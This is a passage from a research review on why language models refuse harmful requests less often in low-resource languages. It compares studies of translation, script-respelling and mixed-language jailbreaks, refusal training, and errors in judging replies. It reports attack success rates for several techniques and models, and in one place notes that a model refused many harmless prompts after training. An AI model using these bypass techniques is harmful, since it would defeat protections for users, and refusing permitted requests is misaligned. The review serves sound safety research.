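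The test requests covered 18 kinds of safety issue, so 15 examples can't have taught the model what counts as harmful in Bengali or Swahili. ChatGPT must already have recognised much of the harm, and the examples presumably made it more ready to refuse. They may not have needed to be in Bengali or Swahili for this, but the team didn't train a version on the English examples alone, so the experiment can't show whether the added languages mattered.

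General caution may also explain part of the effect. When the team trained the model only on unsafe requests, 97.67% of its replies to harmful requests were safe, but its accuracy on XNLI, a reading comprehension test, was 23%. Guessing among the test's three options would give 33%. With no unsafe requests in the training data, 82.33% of replies to harmful requests were safe and XNLI accuracy was 40%.

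*The Language Barrier* reached a much less encouraging result in 2024. The team translated one set of safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, so every language had the same amount. They then trained Llama-2-7B in two ways: by fine-tuning it on good replies, and by following this with reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that a second model rates highly. The table gives harmful replies as a percentage of harmful replies and refusals together, leaving out irrelevant ones:

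| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning on translated examples | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat training | 35.6 | 57.0 |

After fine-tuning on equal amounts of safety data, the safety gap between high- and low-resource languages widened from 3 points to 13. Training only on Hausa, a low-resource language, didn't reduce harmful replies even in low-resource languages, and training on one high-resource language helped only high-resource languages. If a lack of refusal examples were the whole problem, training on Hausa examples should have reduced harmful replies in that language.

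Three problems weaken this test. The reinforcement learning depended on a rating model that picked the better of two replies only 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, so its feedback in those languages was noise. Llama-2 also understood these languages very poorly, and even after fine-tuning, only 28.2% of its replies in them were relevant to the request. Finally, a fairly small model, NLLB-1.3B, translated the training data into languages such as Kamba and Igbo, which added more noise.

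Meta's chat training reduced harmful replies in low-resource languages by 23 points, more than twice the reduction from fine-tuning on examples in those languages. Meta didn't publish the mix of languages it used, but most safety data at the time was in English. More or better safety training may therefore help a low-resource language even when little of it is in that language.

### Safety training in 44 languages

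Results with recent models are far better. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) built a large dataset from templates. To make a template, the researchers took a harmful English prompt, replaced the phrases that made it harmful with labelled gaps, such as one for an illicit substance, and translated the rest. A model then filled the gaps in the target language, once with harmful words and once with innocent ones, which produced a harmful and a harmless prompt with nearly the same wording. In a third version, the model filled the gaps with local groups, places and institutions.

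The training set covers 44 languages and the main test set 60. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on refusals and helpful answers, then trained them further on pairs of better and worse replies that each model had written itself. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on the main test set, in percent:

| Model | Harmful prompts answered, before | After | Harmless prompts refused, before | After |
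|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 19.8 |

In Llama and Apertus, the training made refusals much more accurate. Olmo became more cautious in general and refused about a fifth of the prompts labelled harmless. Native and fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of those labels, so the one-fifth figure may be too high. The training also lowered Llama's score on a test of school mathematics from 84.0% to 68.5%.

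The sparse-data explanation appears to predict this, but Neuwinger and colleagues report that languages absent from the training set improved almost as much as those in it, which the strict version doesn't predict. Training on refusals in 44 languages evidently teaches a model something that isn't specific to any of them. Their main results compare models before and after training on all the languages together, so they don't show how much the same amount of English data would have helped.

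The same work suggests that the gap now varies widely between models. Qwen3.5-27B answered 0.5% of the harmful prompts in English and 0.4% in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B answered none in English and 13.7% in translation. Llama-3.3-70B answered more in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), which neither explanation predicts.

### Training only on English refusals

If a model learns refusals only from English and still refuses in other languages, it can't have needed examples in those languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested this with toxic language. They trained models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) to raise the probability of the non-toxic continuation relative to the toxic one. They then gave the models toxic prompts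 in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of each prompt.

The chance that at least one of the 25 outputs was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama-3-8B. The larger models improved less, probably because training adjusted less than 2% of their parameters.

The improvement varied between languages. The training examples were all in English, so a difference between, say, Spanish and Korean can't be due to how much safety data each received in this training. Li and colleagues measured how often mGPT's vector for a toxic prompt was closest to the vector of its English translation. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages that scored higher on this measure, with a correlation of 0.73. Spanish, Dutch and German were among the languages that improved most, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least.

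This supports the English-centred explanation, or at least the version with a shared space. But Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech also had the least text in mGPT's training corpus, and most of the languages that gained most are related to English, so the correlation can't separate these factors. Writing less toxic text also differs from refusing a request, because a model can avoid certain words without judging what the user wants. And none of the 17 languages is low-resource, because the tool that scored toxicity doesn't cover such languages.

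Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a closer test in 2026, with refusals in 12 European languages. They began with Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. They then used DPO to restore refusals with different mixtures of languages. The higher-resource languages were English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource ones were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

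| Training data | Examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English refusals alone produced most of the reduction in harmful answers in both models. Krasnodębska and colleagues nonetheless conclude that English-only training is insufficient, and their results for the 70B model support this. That model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests after English-only training, against 1.5% after training on a balanced mixture of all 12 languages. They also write that the balanced mixture was best overall for both models, but their figures for the 8B model show lower rates of harmful answers after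 English-only training. The balanced set was 12 times as large, so even the 70B model's improvement may partly reflect the amount of training data.

The English examples must have done more than restore refusals that the original model had already learned in every language. The original 8B model gave harmful answers to 33.7% of Slovenian requests and 34.6% of Latvian ones, while the version retrained in English did so for 2.1% and 6.2%. But the training prompts resembled the test prompts in topic and style, and Meta's original training data was not designed to match them.

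Refusal training also transfers to English. After training with no English examples, the 8B model's rate of harmful answers to English requests fell from 74.7% to 2.5%. This is hard to explain if models learn to refuse only in the languages used in that training.

Training on one language at a time controls for the amount of data. For the 8B model, English examples gave the lowest rates across languages, while Latvian and Lithuanian examples gave the highest rates in other languages. A manual check of 1,200 examples found a valid refusal in every one, so bad refusals in the training data don't explain the difference. The English-centred explanation predicts that English examples will transfer best, but so does any explanation in which the model learns more from examples in languages it knows well.

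The larger model transferred refusals from English less well. This fits Lim and colleagues' finding that larger models process more of a prompt in regions specific to its language, but two models are too few to establish a trend. All 12 languages have far more text than Yoruba or Tajik, where transfer from English should be hardest.

### Separating safety data from pretraining data

Languages with little safety data usually have little pretraining data too. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compared six models in ten languages and found that models gave more unsafe answers in languages where their general accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of –0.70. This correlation could come from weaker pretraining, which lowers accuracy, or from sparse safety data, since developers probably put most of their safety data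 into the same well-resourced languages.

GPT-4o showed little gap between languages in these tests. It gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of plain harmful requests in English, 5.5% in Swahili and 8.0% in Bengali, compared with 6.0%, 45.0% and 54.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o may have had more pretraining in Swahili and Bengali, more safety training, or both.

Researchers who credit one cause often overlook the other. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that Llama-2-Chat was less safe than Vicuna, another early chat model, in English but safer in other languages. The paper attributed the better results in other languages to Llama-2-Chat's stronger pretrained model, but Llama-2-Chat, unlike Vicuna, had also been through dedicated safety training.

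The team behind ChatGPT's 500 training pairs also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages. The model gave unsafe replies to 6.0% of harmful requests in Javanese and 18.7% in Arabic, even though Arabic has much more text online. The team took this as proof that safety training in a language works. But SeaLLM's developers had added Southeast Asian languages to both its pretraining and its fine-tuning.

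*The Language Barrier* comes closest to separating the two explanations, because it held the amount of safety data equal and still found a gap. It attributed the gap to pretraining and tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with further multilingual pretraining. After the same safety fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama-2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow. This is weak support for the pretraining explanation, though more text in the low-resource languages might have had a larger effect.

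According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its refusals even if the new data is harmless. The sparse-data explanation predicts something like this, because the model gains an ability that its safety training never covered. Ordinary forgetting could also explain the result. To rule it out, one would have to fine-tune the same model on an equal amount of harmless English for comparison.

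A proper experiment would vary both the pretraining data and the safety data. Researchers would train copies of one pretrained model on different amounts of ordinary Yoruba text, then give every copy the same English safety training, adding a fixed set of Yoruba refusals for some of the copies at each amount. If extra text alone restored refusals, scarce pretraining data would be the main cause, but if refusals rose only in the copies trained on Yoruba refusals, the cause would be scarce safety data.

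Safety examples in low-resource languages helped Llama-3.1-8B a great deal but did little for Llama-2-7B, which barely followed instructions in those languages. Kargaran and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 matches sentences to their English translations far more often than Llama 2 does. Pretraining may therefore limit what safety data can achieve in a language, and once a model knows the language well enough, a modest amount of safety data in several languages may be sufficient. But the two safety-training experiments also used different examples, translations and training methods.

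### Training without refusals in the target language

Some recent methods try to extend refusals to a language without showing the model any refusals in it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one by Bu and colleagues (2026), who added a training penalty that pushes the vectors for a prompt in different languages to point the same way. The method needs no example replies in the target languages and reportedly improved safety across languages. *LASA* (2026) similarly aims to align safety at a language-neutral "semantic bottleneck" inside the model.

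Lemofouet and colleagues also describe a training-free method by Shin and Hwang (2026). It finds the layers most important for safety in a model that refuses reliably in a high-resource language and transplants them into a model specialised in a low-resource one. The combined model was safer on MultiJail and kept its general abilities. If the transplanted layers came from a model that did not refuse in the low-resource language, the two models' representations must have been close enough for those layers to work.

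These successes are evidence against the strict version of the sparse-data explanation. They are consistent with the steering experiments, in which adding a refusal direction from well-resourced languages restored many refusals without retraining.

*MPO* (2025) measures how strongly a model prefers safe replies to unsafe ones in its dominant language, then trains it to show equally strong preferences in other languages. This worked better than two methods that align the model's representations across languages, which might suggest that poor alignment isn't the main problem. However, those two methods were designed to improve multilingual ability in general, so they may have brought the languages closer together without strengthening the harm signal in particular. Using Arabic, Bengali or Swahili as the reference instead of the dominant language gave no real improvement, although Arabic was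 the second-safest language.

The jailbreak may work only when the harm signal is too weak to trigger the refusals learned in English and the model has learned no refusals in the prompt's language to make up for it. Removing either condition would then stop the jailbreak. That would explain why adding Yoruba refusals and strengthening the harm signal can both succeed, and why the success of one does not refute the explanation behind the other.

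### A repaired route or a separate habit

Training on Yoruba refusals might make harmful Yoruba prompts produce a stronger signal in the shared space, which would support the English-centred explanation or its language-neutral version. It might instead teach the model to refuse in response to features specific to Yoruba, bypassing the shared mechanism. That result would support the sparse-data explanation.

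A simple model shows how to tell them apart. Suppose a model refuses prompt $x$ when

$$s(x)+u(x)>T$$

where $s$ is the harm score along the refusal direction that languages share, $u$ is any push towards refusal from language-specific features, and $T$ is the threshold. Let a harmful Yoruba prompt have $s=3$ before training and a harmless one $s=0$, with $u=0$ for both and $T=6$, so the model answers both. Four kinds of change would make it refuse the harmful prompt:

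| Change made by training | Harm score $s$ | Push $u$ | Threshold $T$ | Harmful prompt after removing the shared direction | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired route | 8 | 0 | 6 | answered | answered |
| Lower threshold | 3 | 0 | 2 | answered | answered |
| Separate habit | 3 | 7 | 6 | refused | answered |
| General caution in Yoruba | 3 | 7 | 6 | refused | refused |

All four would look the same in a test that used only harmful prompts, but three measurements after training would distinguish them. The harm score, measured along the direction found before training, should rise only if the route has improved. Removing that direction should bring back harmful answers unless the model has learned a separate habit or become generally cautious. Testing harmless prompts would then distinguish those two cases. The template dataset suits this last test because its harmless prompts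 share most of their wording with the harmful ones.

Researchers could use the calculation that Oppong and colleagues applied to Twi and Hausa to check whether training had strengthened the signal. Wang and colleagues' test of removing directions across languages would also become more reliable, because a model that regularly refuses Yoruba requests provides enough examples to extract a good Yoruba direction. If that direction were nearly parallel to the English one, and removing either stopped refusals in both languages, the training would have connected Yoruba to the shared mechanism.

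Another test needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers could train a model on Yoruba refusals about weapons and drugs only, then ask it in Yoruba for help with fraud. If the training repaired the route from Yoruba to the refusals the model learned in English, it should refuse these requests too, because it already refuses them in English. Refusal should not extend to fraud if the model learned only a narrow habit of refusing weapons and drugs requests in Yoruba. As a control, researchers could train a copy of the model on the same refusals in English, to check that the Yoruba examples were responsible.

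The closest published measurement is probably by Li and colleagues, who examined mGPT's internals before and after its English training. In the feed-forward part of each layer, individual neurons detect patterns and add fixed vectors to the residual stream. Using an English toxicity classifier, they found 36 of these neurons, out of about 197,000, that contributed to toxic text. Toxic prompts in many languages activate these 36 neurons, and the vectors they add raise the probability of related words in several languages at once. Manually lowering their activity cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

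After the English training, these neurons became less active in every language, so the training had changed a mechanism that the languages already shared. This is good evidence for how English training spreads, but we can infer little from it about what training on Yoruba refusals would do, because a model can hardly learn a habit specific to Yoruba from English examples.

It is also unclear whether later training changes how a model aligns languages internally. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that Aya-Expanse maps other languages onto English-aligned representations more strongly than the older Aya-23, and attributes this to training on human preferences. But Bayazit and colleagues found little systematic shift towards English after instruction tuning. Neither study compared a model's representations of harmful prompts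 before and after it learned to refuse them in a new language, which is the comparison needed here.

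## Poor comprehension, unusual script and measurement error as explanations

The explanations considered so far assume that a model understands a harmful request in Yoruba and still doesn't refuse it. In some apparent failures, the model may instead have misunderstood the request, and others may come from a bad translation or a wrongly graded reply. Such errors could produce a gap of 5 percentage points between English and another language, but they are very unlikely to produce the gap of nearly 90 points that Ivanova found between English and Tajik.

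### Why middling ability may be the most dangerous

To give a harmful answer, a model has to know the language well enough to write something usable, and it has to not refuse. Let $c$ be the probability that it could give a usable answer and $r$ the probability that it refuses a request it could answer:

$$\text{harmful rate}=c\,(1-r)$$

As a model gets better at a language, both $c$ and $r$ tend to rise, and they push the harmful rate in opposite directions. With invented figures:

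| Ability in the language | Could answer ($c$) | Refuses ($r$) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Middling | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong | 98% | 98% | 2% |

The jailbreak rate peaks in the middle if models become able to answer before they reliably refuse. The delay in refusal could come from a weak harm signal or from a lack of refusals in the training data, but poor comprehension doesn't explain it.

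Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, found signs of this pattern in 59 open models ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They translated 70 harmful questions into six languages. Among models whose developers support only English, harmful answers were generally more common in Chinese and Italian than in Bengali and Swahili, the reverse of the GPT-4 result. The team suspects that these models picked up some Chinese and Italian from stray text in pretraining but can't write coherent Swahili, so the attack fails even when the model doesn't refuse. In models that support many languages, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2, harmful answers were relatively common in Arabic and Korean, which the team classes as medium-resource.

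This account is a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues compared rates of harmful replies without measuring comprehension separately. The classifier that scored the replies is also a version of Llama-2-13B, and it may miss harmful content in Swahili if the replies aren't translated first.

Figures from Atil and colleagues contain a similar case, which they don't discuss. These are the percentages of unsafe replies to 200 plain harmful requests:

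| Model | English | Korean | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 20.0 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 |

The larger model was safer in nine of the ten languages tested. Swahili was the only exception, both in that test and on a second set of 520 requests. The larger model may know enough Swahili to answer requests that the smaller one garbles. This can't be checked from the published rates, because they leave out invalid replies.

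Poor comprehension can therefore explain why refusals disappear, as they did in GPT-4's mostly unclear Hmong replies, but it can't explain coherent harmful answers. Partial comprehension might explain those, because a model could understand the topic and the task but miss the one word that makes the request harmful. This is close to the second link of the English-centred explanation, in which the prompt only partly reaches the shared space.

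### The same language in another script

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found that changing the spelling of a request strongly affects refusal, which shouldn't happen if refusal depended only on how much text or safety data a language has. Their benchmark covers 18 languages in four resource tiers, from English and Chinese at the top to Yoruba, Zulu and Guarani at the bottom. It uses 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one with nearly the same wording.

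The team produced four kinds of altered text: plain translations, translations that had made an extra round trip through English, text that mixed English with the other language, and text respelled in a different script. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. These are two of their results, as the percentage of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse:

| Language and model | Plain translation | After a round trip | Respelled in Latin letters |
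|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 48 | 99 |
| Korean, Aya-Expanse-8B | 14 | 51 | 98 |

Respelling a Hindi request doesn't change its language, its meaning or the model's Hindi training. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a language's script, rather than its resource level, determines how vulnerable it is to respelling.

Tokenisation is the likely reason, though the team didn't measure it. A common Hindi word in its own script splits into tokens that often appear together in the training text. In Latin letters, it splits into different tokens, some of which appear mainly in unrelated English words, so romanised Hindi is in effect another language with little training text.

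Latin letters made refusals less likely, even though they make a prompt look more like English. The English-centred explanation can account for this only if it depends on meaning rather than surface resemblance. In that version, unfamiliar spelling prevents the early layers from assembling the right concepts, so the prompt never properly reaches the shared space. But the other explanations predict the same result, because developers are unlikely to have included many refusals in respelled Hindi, and a model may not understand it.

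Misunderstanding is a serious possibility because of how the team counted successes. They discarded replies that were very short, contained damaged characters or were in the wrong language, and counted any other reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, including fluent answers to misread questions. The team thinks respelling destroys the internal representation of harm. If so, many of the replies may have been about something else. Similarly, translating a request into English and back may remove what made it harmful, so that answering it is no longer a failure. The team instead suggests that the new phrasing weakens the detection of harm.

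Some of the figures are hard to believe. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so respelling it can do little more than remove accents and dots. Yet Qwen answered 75% of harmful Yoruba prompts in plain translation and none after respelling. For Aya, the paper describes 95% compliance in the lowest tier but gives an average of about 35% for plain translations in that tier. The contrast between scripts is probably real, since it appeared in all three models, but the exact rates are less reliable.

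The mixed-language prompts also bear on the English-centred explanation, since including English in a prompt evidently isn't enough to trigger a refusal. Llama answered 82% of the prompts that combined English with Yoruba and 85% of those that combined English with Zulu.

### Detecting harm and activating refusal

The paired prompts in *Minionese* are also relevant to the dispute about harm signals, because a classifier can hardly separate them by topic. It could have done so with the prompts that Aziz and colleagues used.

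Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers at every layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain translation. The AUC was at least 0.85 in all three models for the upper three language tiers, but fell almost to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers therefore propose two kinds of failure: in languages such as Swahili and Hindi, the model detects harm but the signal stays below the threshold for refusal, while in the lowest tier detection breaks down.

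The second half of that proposal conflicts with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, who reported AUCs far above 0.5 in Yoruba in two of the same models. They measured earlier layers, which may fully explain the conflict, though topic may also have raised their scores. Translation errors are another possible explanation. Paired prompts differ in only a few words, so one mistranslated phrase can erase the difference between them, and machine translation is worst in the lowest tier.

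The team also adjusted the English refusal direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts in as many languages as possible, but it still hardly separated them in Swahili or in the lowest tier. Oppong and colleagues likewise found that almost none of the English signal remains in such languages. Mismatched datasets may have distorted their result, but can't explain the team's.

They then compared two positions in the prompt, which neither Aziz's team nor Oppong's had done. They measured the harm signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the last marker before the reply. If weak detection causes weak refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The correlation was positive in Qwen (0.53) but strongly negative in Llama (–0.68) and Aya (–0.79).

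These negative correlations are hard to reconcile with the fourth link, at least in its simple form. They suggest that in two of the three models, something other than the strength of the harm signal determines whether the model refuses. Ifebi and colleagues nonetheless say that the refusal mechanism is intact and only lacks sufficient input. They classified each language and layer by type of failure and found mostly mixed cases, in which both signals were weak, and none in which a strong harm signal failed to produce refusal. However, this classification depends on a fixed threshold, and they did not use interventions to confirm it.

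### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A model's rate of harmful replies in Swahili depends on its general caution, the difficulty of the prompts and any effect of the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these with *item response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. They collected 1.9 million replies to the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages from 61 model configurations. These configurations cover 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them run at four settings that control how random the output is.

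Their model has four main quantities:

| Symbol | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | how safely a model responds in general |
| $\beta$ | how hard a prompt is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma$ | how much harder a language makes all prompts |
| $\tau$ | how much harder one prompt is in one language, beyond $\beta$ and $\gamma$ |

The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is:

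$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The term $\delta$ accounts for a model doing better or worse in a particular language than its general score suggests, and $\alpha$ is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In English, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are all zero.

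Suppose a model has $\theta=2$ and a prompt has $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=2$. In English, the model responds safely 95% of the time. If Swahili adds $\gamma=0.3$, the figure falls to 92%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in Swahili, with $\tau=1.5$, it falls to 35%. An average over prompts would hide that one prompt causes most of the drop in safe responses.

The data can't separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$, because adding 1 to a language's $\gamma$ and subtracting 1 from each of its $\tau$ values doesn't change the predictions. The team therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and kept their $\tau$ close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when some prompts became harder and others easier, but it did worse than picking prompts at random when half became harder and none easier. The method could therefore attribute the effect to the wrong parameter if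 a language made many prompts harder at once.

### Models that are less safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of unsafe replies of all ten languages. The English-centred and sparse-data explanations both predict the reverse.

The count overstates how widespread this is. It consists of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The DeepSeek configurations are a single model with different settings, and only about 3% of its replies were unsafe, so its ranking of languages may depend on a few prompts. The effect is large in Grok, whose models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. In the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

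Poor comprehension doesn't explain Grok's better results in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had another model check whether Grok's replies showed that it had misunderstood the prompt, and only 2.2% did. After they corrected for this, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language. The MultiJail prompts might work best in English because they were originally in English, but a second dataset, XSafety, also gave 22 such configurations out of 53, this time including eight from the GPT family and fewer from Grok.

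The team doesn't identify a mechanism but suggests that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. For example, a developer might have trained a model to be permissive in English, and that permissiveness might not have fully carried over to Bengali. Whatever the reason, a model can recognise enough of a Bengali request to refuse it more often than the English original, so weak refusal isn't inevitable in low-resource languages.

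A single factor accounts for most of the variation in safety between these models, so a model that refuses one type of harmful request usually refuses the others. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, but the evidence is weak because a developer that invests more in safety training will probably improve refusals of every type, whatever the mechanism. The number of factors also depends on the tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, including one for strictness of refusal and one for truthfulness.

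When the team sent the same prompt ten times, models switched between safe and unsafe replies more often in low-resource languages than in English. One would expect this if harm signals in those languages lie close to the threshold for refusal, though uncertain comprehension could have the same effect. The switching also makes a test with one reply per prompt less reliable in the low-resource languages under study than in English.

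### Mistranslated prompts

Excluding the 40 reference prompts, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than each language's overall effect would predict. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. The hardest prompts tended to concern physical crimes such as theft and weapons offences, rather than abstract harms such as discrimination.

Zhang and colleagues found that bad translation explains only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. It matters more in the extreme cases, as they found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest gaps. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, so a high unsafe rate for such a prompt may reflect a flaw in the test more than a failure of the model to refuse.

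Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found notable problems or worse in 11%, although human translators had supposedly produced the dataset. They didn't rate the Javanese or Swahili prompts, where the gaps were largest. For those languages, the low figure depends on automatic measures of translation quality, which may be less reliable there.

The native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had large gaps despite perfect translations. They judged that 12 involved something culturally foreign, such as an American racial slur, or a framing that sounded less threatening in their language. The sample is small, but it shows how a prompt can become less harmful without any translation error. Some prompts were hardly harmful to begin with. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as mostly or entirely benign, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit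 card.

Translation errors can also make a model look safer than it is. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translation quality limited the success rate of attacks on commercial models. In longer conversations, isiXhosa and isiZulu, which had the worst translations, produced fewer harmful replies but more irrelevant and nonsensical ones. The lower rates of harmful replies therefore probably reflect bad translation rather than better safety training.

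### Errors in judging replies

Most studies use a language model to judge the replies, and its errors can create a gap where none exists. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful replies, $t$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe replies that it wrongly labels harmful:

$$\text{measured rate}=t\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

A judge's errors can make harmful replies look more common in one language than another when the true rates are the same. If 2% of replies are harmful in both English and Yoruba, and the judge catches 95% of the harmful ones but mislabels 2% of safe replies in English and 10% in Yoruba, the measured rates are 3.9% and 11.7%. But to turn a true rate of 5% into a measured 92%, the judge would have to mislabel more than nine out of ten safe replies. Human checks have not found error rates close to that. Two people who checked 300 replies for Zhang and colleagues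 agreed with the judge's safe or unsafe labels on 93% and 97% of them.

On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, agreement averaged 0.96 in English and about 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali. It was 1 in Swahili, but there the human checkers relied on Google Translate. With only 30 replies per language, a single disagreement changes the result noticeably. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. When unsafe rates are this low, a difference of 3 percentage points between two languages could be judging error.

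Many studies translate replies back into English before judging them. This can help a judge that reads Yoruba badly, but translation software may also turn a garbled reply into fluent English or lose the detail that made it harmful. Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that GPT-4o judged replies more accurately without back-translation. Ifebi and colleagues, who used back-translation, report full agreement with human judgments on a random sample but warn of possible bias in the lowest tier. Whether back-translation helps probably depends on the judge and the language.

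How researchers count unclear replies can matter even more than who judges them. In the GPT-4 experiment by Yong and colleagues, 29% of the Hmong replies were harmful. Counting every non-refusal as a success, as *Minionese* does, would raise the success rate to 95%, and excluding unclear replies, as *The Language Barrier* does, would raise it to 86%.

### The gap in recent commercial models

Simple translation has become much less effective against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski found it largely ineffective on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-3-mini, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of single requests; the rates were 13.0% in Kiswahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. Language affected how often replies were irrelevant, but its effect on how often they were harmful wasn't statistically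 significant.

That doesn't prove the gap has closed, because English still had the lowest rate of harmful responses in every model, and the test used only 47 prompts, too few to detect a small difference reliably. Its results also conflict with the finding that Grok and DeepSeek are least safe in English, which came from different versions of these models and many more prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4 shows no consistent safety gap between English and lower-resource languages. Atil and colleagues found that it gave unsafe replies to 6.0% of plain requests in both English and Swahili, 2.5% in Telugu and 1.5% in Bengali. For Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, the rates were 13.5% in English, 33.0% in Swahili, 49.5% in Telugu and 38.0% in Bengali.

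The size of the gap in the flagship models of 2026 is unclear. The newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, are mostly smaller and cheaper than their developers' best. Anthropic reports "high harmless response rates" on single harmful requests in the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5, but does not separate the results by language there. An overall rate can hide a large gap between languages. If 2% of the test prompts were in low-resource languages and the model answered half of those, its overall harmful rate would rise by only 1 percentage point.

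### Why closed products reveal little about representations

Even precise rates for each language wouldn't show how a commercial model represents harm, because the model may not be the only thing that blocks a request. A developer can add a filter that checks the request before the model sees it and another that checks the reply. If these act independently, the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is:

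$$P(\text{harmful answer})=(1-b_{\text{in}})(1-r)\,c\,(1-b_{\text{out}})$$

Here $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are the shares that the two filters block, and $r$ and $c$ have the same meaning as before. Suppose a model could answer every harmful Yoruba request and refuses only 40% of them. If an output filter blocks 95% of the harmful answers, users receive harmful answers to 3% of requests, the same share as if the model refused 97% without filters. Conversely, if the filters worked well in English and badly in Yoruba, a model with identical harm signals in both languages would appear much less safe in Yoruba.

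Such safeguards can change test results noticeably, so the results for a protected system may not match those for the model alone. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's cybersecurity tests when both run without safeguards, but the two perform about the same with them. Those tests measure hacking ability, however, not refusals in Yoruba.

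When a closed product gives a harmful answer, we know that the model wrote it and no filter stopped it. A refusal is less informative because it could have come from either the model or a filter. The original GPT-4 result is therefore good evidence that the model itself failed to refuse, but the low rates of harmful answers from newer products can't show that their models now represent Zulu requests more like English ones.

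Open models avoid this problem. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B had almost no gap and Olmo-3.1-32B had a large one. Researchers could measure both models' harm scores in each language to see whether Qwen has stronger harm signals or refuses at a lower threshold.
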